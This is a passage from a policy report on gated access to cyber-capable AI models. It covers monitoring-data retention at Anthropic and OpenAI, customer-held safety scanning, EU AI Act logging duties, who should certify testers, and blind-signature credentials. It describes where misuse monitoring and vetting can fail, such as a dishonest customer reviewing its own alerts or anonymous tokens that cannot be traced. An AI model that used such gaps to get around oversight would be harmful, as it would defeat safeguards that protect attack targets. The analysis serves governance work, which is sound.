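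Keeping requests for 30 days may also be too short. An attacker can hold an exploit for months before using it. By then, Anthropic will have deleted the request that helped create it, unless that request was flagged. Anthropic argues that comparing activity across sessions requires data from "a meaningful period of time", but it has not published an argument for choosing 30 days.

### Monitoring data that the customer stores

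Anthropic intends to replace the temporary exemption with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it announced on 1 September and opened as a public beta on 23 November. The customer stores the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, and software scans it for signs of misuse. For Mythos and Fable, the customer must still keep the data there for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the system as a response to more than 100 companies, including the largest US banks, many of which needed their own staff to do any human review.

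When the software detects a possible problem, it creates a Safety Case. This lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but includes no prompts or outputs. The customer can send the case to the system that collects its other security alerts. Anthropic also gets an alert, without the underlying text. The customer's staff review the transcripts and report back.

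That review may be difficult. The stored data can include prompts, outputs and the model's reasoning, but in a protected form that the customer's own staff cannot read directly, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). On Anthropic's own platform, EFS also covers only requests made through the Messages API, the company's main interface for developers. It does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions with Anthropic's managed agents. The bank would be wise to keep its own readable copy of each request, with the matching transcript ID.

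EFS is well suited to catching a thief or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to know about both. It is less suited to catching a dishonest customer, which would be investigating itself. Anthropic could still act on the alert, but it would have to decide without seeing the text or rely on the customer's explanation.

Customers of Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, have a further difficulty because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of automated safety flags that Anthropic requires by default in its Cyber Verification Program. For now, they can join only if they have an exemption from data retention. Anthropic says that customers using EFS will be able to apply once it is available. The public beta of EFS already includes Bedrock, but the program's rules still describe EFS as forthcoming, so a bank on Bedrock should ask whether using the beta is enough.

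### OpenAI's retention settings

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law or a serious risk requires it. Approved customers can choose Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps their content out of the logs, or zero data retention, which also stops OpenAI from storing responses for later retrieval. Approval for Daybreak does not include either option.

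In August, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without showing the content to its staff. A customer with zero data retention keeps the content in its own storage. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. The customer can share more if it wants to appeal. OpenAI requires this system for any project that combines GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

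After notifying a customer in writing, OpenAI can also declare a model ineligible for zero retention for that customer. The customer's content then falls under one of the last two arrangements in the table.

| Arrangement | Where prompts and outputs stay | What the AI company's staff can read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rule for Mythos and Fable | With Anthropic, Amazon or Google, for 30 days | Content, through a controlled process, mainly after an automated flag |
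| Anthropic's exemption | Not stored, except for legal reasons or to combat misuse | Classifier results |
| Anthropic's EFS | The customer's cloud, for 30 days | Alerts and other metadata |
| OpenAI's default | With OpenAI, for up to 30 days | Logs that may contain content |
| OpenAI's zero data retention | Not stored | No content |
| The same with Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage | The category and severity of an alert |
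| OpenAI's Private Retention | With OpenAI, in encrypted logs | No content, unless the law requires human review |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags it | Flagged content |

Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have moved closer together since August. In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia contrasted Anthropic, which wanted enough content to investigate a case, with OpenAI, which wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. EFS now resembles the approach he attributed to OpenAI. He also warned, in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), that Private Safety Processing does not give a company a forensic record and that zero retention shifts investigation to the customer.

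The customer must still trust that the scanning software reports only what it should. Remote attestation could help. A computer's processor signs a statement of which software it is running, and the customer checks the statement before releasing any data. *OpenPcc* (2026) combines remote attestation with verifiable software logs in a prototype for running language models privately. But a scanner that reports only what it should can still make mistakes. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining problems. Appeals are especially awkward because a reviewer at OpenAI can't correct a false alert without evidence that only the customer can provide.

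### Logs that the customer keeps

Neither the AI company nor the bank can reconstruct an incident alone:

| Fact | AI company's records | Bank's records |
|---|---|---|
| Project, model and time | Yes | Yes, if its gateway notes them |
| Employee behind a shared service account | No | Yes |
| Prompt and output | For a limited time, or not at all | For as long as the bank chooses |
| Permission from the target's owner | No | Yes, in the test order |
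| Traffic that reached the target | No | Yes, on the bank's own network |

A gateway between the testers and the AI company is the natural place for the bank to keep its main log, because each employee's login and requests pass through it. The gateway can also store the request ID that the company returns.

OpenAI offers API organizations an audit log of account changes, such as new keys and new project members, and owners of Claude Enterprise accounts can export a similar log. These logs cover administration rather than the content of requests. Before relying on one, the bank should turn a restricted tier on and off in a test project and check that the log records both changes.

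Evidence of a model's tool actions is easy to lose. When the model runs commands in OpenAI's hosted shell, OpenAI deletes the temporary machine's files once the machine expires, so the bank has to save any evidence before then. If the model sends data to an outside service, that service's rules determine what it keeps.

A thief who opened the bank's copy would find working exploits and a list of the bank's weaknesses. The bank can reduce this risk by encrypting the full text, requiring two people to open it and deleting it after a fixed period. It can keep the digests much longer because they reveal little if they leak.

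### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) imposes logging duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it is working. Once these rules apply, Articles 19 and 26 will require the system's provider and the organization using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Banks must keep the logs as part of the records that financial regulation already requires.

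The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include penetration testing. It does include safety components of critical infrastructure, but the preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The fictional bank would therefore have to log the system that decides on a customer's loan, but the Act alone would not require it to log a model that writes exploits for its payment servers.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model and report serious incidents. It does not require them to record each request to a restricted function.

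Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 leaves out much of what an investigator at the bank would need. It sets detailed minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. For other systems, it does not specifically require logs to record the user's name, the tier of access, the target owner's permission or the administrator who granted access. Nor does it require a hash chain or an outside witness for those systems. A bank that wants those records has to require them in its contracts or create them itself.

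## Who should issue credentials and who should check the issuer

A bank can require its own staff to keep good records, but OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether the bank gets a credential. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work. Anthropic compared its access tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated attack operations five times each. Without approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Four attempts succeeded with Defense Access and 34 with Red Team Access. These are Anthropic's own results on one benchmark, but the model was the same throughout, so whoever grants the tier largely determines what a customer can do.

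### Four possible issuers

An AI company could keep making this decision for its own users or accept other companies' decisions. Alternatively, an independent body could certify testers, or a government could license them.

| | Each company certifies its own users | Companies recognize one another's decisions | An independent body certifies | A government licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Best | Good for a company's own models only | Depends on what companies disclose | Depends on companies and state testers |
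| Speed | Days to weeks | Immediate for anyone already approved | Slow at first, then quick | Weeks to months |
| Consistency | Varies by company | High, but at the most lenient company's standard | High | High within one country |
| Conflict of interest | Sells to those it approves | The same, with pressure to be lenient | May depend on applicants' fees | Has military, spying and trade aims |
| Privacy | Each company keeps its own file | Companies share results or files | One body holds many files | The state learns who tests what |
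| Reach across borders | Wide, unless the home government objects | The same | Potentially wide | Narrow without treaties |

OpenAI and Anthropic currently certify their own users, and neither company's published rules provide for accepting the other's approvals. Mutual recognition would spare honest testers a second application, but it would make every company depend on the weakest vetting. Suppose each of four companies independently catches 90% of malicious applicants. A malicious applicant who applies to all four has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of being approved by at least one. Under mutual recognition, that approval would give access to all four companies' models instead of just one company's.

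Competition could weaken the vetting further. Policy researchers warned in a June 2025 plan for differential access that AI companies have a commercial incentive to undercut one another by offering access with less monitoring. There is also no obvious leader for mutual recognition. The closest effort is a project by Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common way to judge the severity of jailbreaks, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. A shared scale would help the companies compare safeguards, but not decide which developers to approve.

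Independent certification has clearer support. The same policy researchers suggest that an outside body could accredit people as cyber experts, because it may know the field better than the AI company does and because an applicant may compete with that company. Anthropic already accepts accreditation from CREST, an industry body, and from CHECK, a British government scheme for firms that test public-sector systems. It treats this accreditation as evidence and still makes the decision itself.

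A sensible division of responsibility would have an outside body certify people and firms, whose skills change slowly, and have the AI company decide which functions each certificate gives access to, since that can change with every model. The outside body would need income that doesn't depend on how many applicants it passes.

A government can draw on intelligence about foreign spies and criminal groups that no company has, but it is slow. US export rules give officials up to 90 days to settle a licence application or refer it to the President. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a 90-day wait would use up about two fifths to three quarters of a defender's head start.

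### The differential-access proposal

The UK AI Security Institute supported the June 2025 proposal, which began with a complaint about how AI companies restrict their models. Companies typically consider how criminals might misuse an ability, the researchers argued, without systematically asking which defenders could use it safely. They described three forms of access:

- **Promote Access** suits lower-risk abilities. The company opens them widely and may offer discounts or technical help to defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt them.
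- **Manage Access** suits medium-risk abilities. The company checks identities and gives more trusted defenders more access.
- **Deny by Default** suits the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would let a small gang operate like a nation state. Only a few defenders get access, or they receive results without touching the model.

To choose between them, a company would rate the model's skill in each area of cyber work from 0 (none) to 6 (a well-resourced nation state) and use the highest score. It would also rate defenders on how securely they could use the model and how much people depend on them. Apple would score highly on both. A water utility is critical but may lack the staff to use an advanced tool safely. Independent bug hunters can adopt tools quickly, but the researchers expected them to be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities rose sharply.

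The proposal includes an authorization scheme for these independent researchers. Classifiers would block most users' requests for dual-use work, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit. To get such help, a researcher would have to pass an identity check, accept more detailed logging and authenticate again each time they used the restricted functions. The scheme might cover tens of thousands of people, because independent researchers help secure open-source software that many companies depend on.

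Fear of lawsuits could stop a company from offering vetted access. In the invented vetting example, 10 of the 9,415 approved applicants were malicious. If a court made the company pay $10 million for the harm each of them did, the average cost per approval would be about $10,600. An honest researcher who paid $200 a month for a year would bring in only $2,400, so the company would expect to lose money by approving applicants at that price.

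The policy researchers therefore suggest a legal safe harbour, which would protect a company from liability for an agreed range of functions as long as it kept appropriate safeguards. Independent researchers would get similar protection for security research with the tools. Since 2022, US federal prosecutors have had a policy of not charging people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, but that policy does not protect an AI company from civil claims. A safe harbour would also remove one of the company's reasons to vet carefully, and its conditions would mean little unless someone outside the company checked that they were met.

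Several later programmes resemble parts of the proposal. That is weak evidence of influence, since Wybitul was proposing similar checks in the same year.

| Part of the proposal | Closest later programme | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers under Manage Access | Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program | The tiers depend more on the work than on how critical the holder is |
| Authorization for independent researchers | Daybreak Blue and Defense Access | Individuals mostly cannot get the tiers for writing exploits |
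| A small coalition of major software and security firms | Project Glasswing | Glasswing grew to about 200 organizations |
| Attack testing as a service, without access to the model | Managed services that use Claude or Daybreak | A government might have run the proposed service |

Project Glasswing has the largest published results of these programs. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic surveyed only some partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The count supports giving major software makers early access, but it can't show whether Anthropic chose the right 200 organizations or whether a larger group would have done better.

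### What US officials decide

The US government now takes part in some of these decisions, most regularly through the joint reviews for Specialized Access. Anthropic doesn't say which agency takes part, what officials look for or whether they can veto an applicant. A European bank that wanted to test interbank systems would go through the same review.

OpenAI has separate terms for government access. In August 2026, these limited it to defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government environment or "government-validated protected infrastructure". Contractors could use it only for that work, and the terms excluded offensive operations and general corporate security. The fictional bank could therefore have used it only to support systems within that scope, and would have needed ordinary Daybreak access for the rest. OpenAI made the final decision on who qualified, but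 didn't explain in its terms how a government validates infrastructure.

Officials had a much more direct role when they partly restored Mythos 5 on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick approved a list of "trusted partners". It included more than 100 organizations, many of them already in Project Glasswing, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Listed organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff no longer needed an export licence, but licensing restrictions remained for everyone else. Even after the government lifted the wider controls, Anthropic was restoring Mythos 5 only to US-based organizations with federal approval, according to Newsday.

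Also on 26 June, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the government approved the model's early users, but Reuters says OpenAI vetted them and shared their details with the authorities. Only government approval would give officials control over OpenAI's customer list.

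A civil liberties group and an affected company both criticized the selection. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression told Reuters, "No one knows how these companies are picked." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Altman has a commercial interest in choosing OpenAI's customers himself, but that interest has no bearing on Coleman's complaint about secrecy.

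The legal basis is also unsettled. Export rules developed around identifiable items, such as files, that one party transfers to another. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that they are an awkward fit for a model that stays on American computers and answers requests from abroad. Officials could treat the model's weights, its answers or the ability itself as the export. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, worries that officials are settling such questions through individual orders, which can accumulate into a set of rules without public consultation. The June directive was a private letter, so a company that wanted to comply with the same standard could not read it.

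A government can have conflicts of interest too. In March, the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Anthropic sued (Gold, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*). Three months later, another federal department was deciding which of Anthropic's customers could use Mythos 5. There is no evidence that the dispute affected the list of approved customers, but outsiders cannot rule it out because the list is unpublished.

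### What foreign applicants and allies have said

US control over access has frustrated allied governments. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reports that the UK AI Security Institute said in a letter published in September that Anthropic had made clear no organization outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Around the same time, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had reviewed them.

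The White House reversed that request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The dispute concerned safety testers, but customers are dependent in the same way. Narayan warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did gain access to an older model, Mythos 5, by 10 September, after Brussels had negotiated for it. The European Commission has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) describes as an attempt to stop Europe's access to important AI from depending on the discretion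 of foreign states.

Some Americans agree with the allies. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, argued in November that the US government should not have withheld Mythos from its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. David Wroe of the Australian organization Good Ancestors welcomed her comments but said he understood why the US was careful about access to such powerful tools, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

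National licensing would become harder to operate if other governments copied it. A bank that tested one payment system from offices in London, New York and Sydney might need three licences to use the same model. Allies could avoid this by recognizing one another's licences, but a tester approved by the most lenient government would then have access in every participating country.

### Objections to company control

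An AI company has commercial reasons to approve or reject applicants that have little to do with safety. It earns money from the customers it approves, which could make it lenient with a large bank. It may also compete with an applicant. For example, a security firm that wants to build Claude into its own code scanner needs Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic sells a competing scanner, Claude Security. There appears to be no public case of either company rejecting a rival for commercial reasons, but a firm that doesn't know why it was rejected would struggle to prove a commercial motive.

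The names of successful applicants can be secret too. When Anthropic gave another 150 organizations access to Mythos in June, it said they came from 15 countries but declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). This is defensible, because thieves could use a public list to choose whose credentials to steal. But an auditor could read the list in confidence without creating that risk.

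Employees of the AI company are harder to supervise because some of them need more access than any customer, since someone has to find out what a new model can do before anyone has built safeguards for it. The rules OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their programmes cover customers but don't explain how employees qualify. The reported access to Mythos Preview through an Anthropic contractor suggests that this gap is a practical weakness as well as a question of fairness.

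A company could apply its rules for customers to its own staff. Each employee's access would need a stated reason, an expiry date and approval from someone outside their team. The people who approve customers shouldn't be able to approve their own access. As with the bank's log, an outsider would also need to hold part of the record of employees' requests.

The strongest argument for leaving companies in charge is that they know their models. After the Amazon report on Fable 5, a licensing office would probably have had to ask Anthropic to build the new classifier. A company can also suspend a stolen key without waiting for an official to review the case.

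These advantages justify letting the company design its safeguards and suspend access in an emergency, but not letting it make the final decision about a rejected competitor or its own employees. An outside reviewer could obtain most of the technical knowledge those decisions require.

### Proving "approved tester" without a name

An independent certifier could let testers use several companies' models without revealing the testers' identities to the companies. The basic technique is the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the early 1980s. It lets a certifier sign a token without seeing it.

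In an example with very small numbers, the certifier publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. After each multiplication, everyone divides by 33 and keeps only the remainder.

1. The tester chooses a token, 5, and a random number, 2, to hide it. They calculate 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and send 7 to the certifier.
2. The certifier checks the tester's identity and qualifications. It then signs the 7 by raising it to its secret power. 7⁷ leaves 28.
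3. The tester divides 28 by the hiding number, 2, and gets 14. This is a valid signature on 5, which the certifier has never seen.
4. The tester sends 5 and 14 to the AI company, which calculates 14³. The remainder is 5, so the signature is valid.

Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and sign a hash of the token, which makes forgery infeasible. Since the certifier can't see what it is signing, it needs a separate key for each kind of credential. For example, a signature made with one key might mean only "approved tester, December 2026".

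Even if the certifier and the AI company compared their records, the signature would not reveal which tester had used the token, but other details might. A tester who pastes in the bank's source code or pays with the bank's card has probably identified the bank. Anonymity is also weak in a small group, such as the people one organization can enrol in Specialized Access, who number at most 25.

The same property makes misuse hard to trace. If someone uses an anonymous token to get an exploit and attacks a hospital with it, investigators can't trace the token to a person. If the certifier learns that a particular tester is a criminal, it can't tell which tokens to cancel, but it can refuse to sign new ones and wait for the old ones to expire. The AI company can block a token it has seen misused, but the tester may have others, or may have sold some.

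Pseudonyms would solve part of this problem. The tester's credential would contain a secret number, which software would use to calculate a different but permanent pseudonym for each AI company. OpenAI could then recognize a returning tester, look for patterns in their requests and ban them. But it could not match that pseudonym to the one Anthropic sees, so a criminal who split a project between the two companies might look harmless to both.

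To make tracing possible, the tester could also attach their encrypted name, with the key split between the certifier and a court so that neither could read the name alone. This gives up some privacy, because the two together could identify any tester, and a government might force them to. An issuer probably couldn't accept more anonymity than this for functions that write working exploits, but full anonymity would suit functions whose misuse does less damage. OpenAI and Anthropic currently require a legal name from every individual applicant, so either system would be a large change.

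### What an outsider can check today

Outsiders can check more about the models than about who gets to use them. The UK AI Security Institute tests major developers' models before release under voluntary agreements, though the dispute in September showed that the US government can interrupt this testing. ITPro reports that Anthropic has also promised the US government earlier access to models that could affect national security, and information about jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. Neither arrangement lets rejected applicants or the public see approval decisions.

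The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from companies that develop general-purpose models, and test the models itself or through independent experts. The Commission could use these powers to ask how a company restricts a dangerous function when checking whether the company has reduced serious risks. The powers aren't meant for deciding whether the company treated a testing firm fairly.

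California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and assess catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. It also protects certain employees who report dangers, which could include reckless use by colleagues. But it doesn't require an outside audit of who holds a credential or why.

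| Question | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|
| What must an applicant prove? | Detailed lists from Anthropic, general criteria from OpenAI |
| How capable is the model? | Results that testers choose or have permission to publish |
| Who holds a credential? | Only what holders, companies or journalists disclose |
| How many applicants does each company reject, and why? | Apparently no regular figures |
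| Do competitors fare worse? | Nothing systematic |
| Which employees use restricted functions? | Nothing systematic |

An auditor with access to the files could investigate the last three questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company approves 80% of ordinary applicants but only 20 of 40 competing firms. At the ordinary rate, about 32 of the 40 would have succeeded, and chance would almost never produce a shortfall of 12. The competitors might still have sent weaker evidence, so the auditor would need to compare their applications with similar ones from other firms.

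Anthropic lets applicants download a copy of their application and the terms they accepted, so a rejected firm could show an auditor what it had submitted. The auditor would still need the company's own records, including the reviewer's notes and any advice from US officials, and no law or public commitment by either company appears to guarantee access to them.
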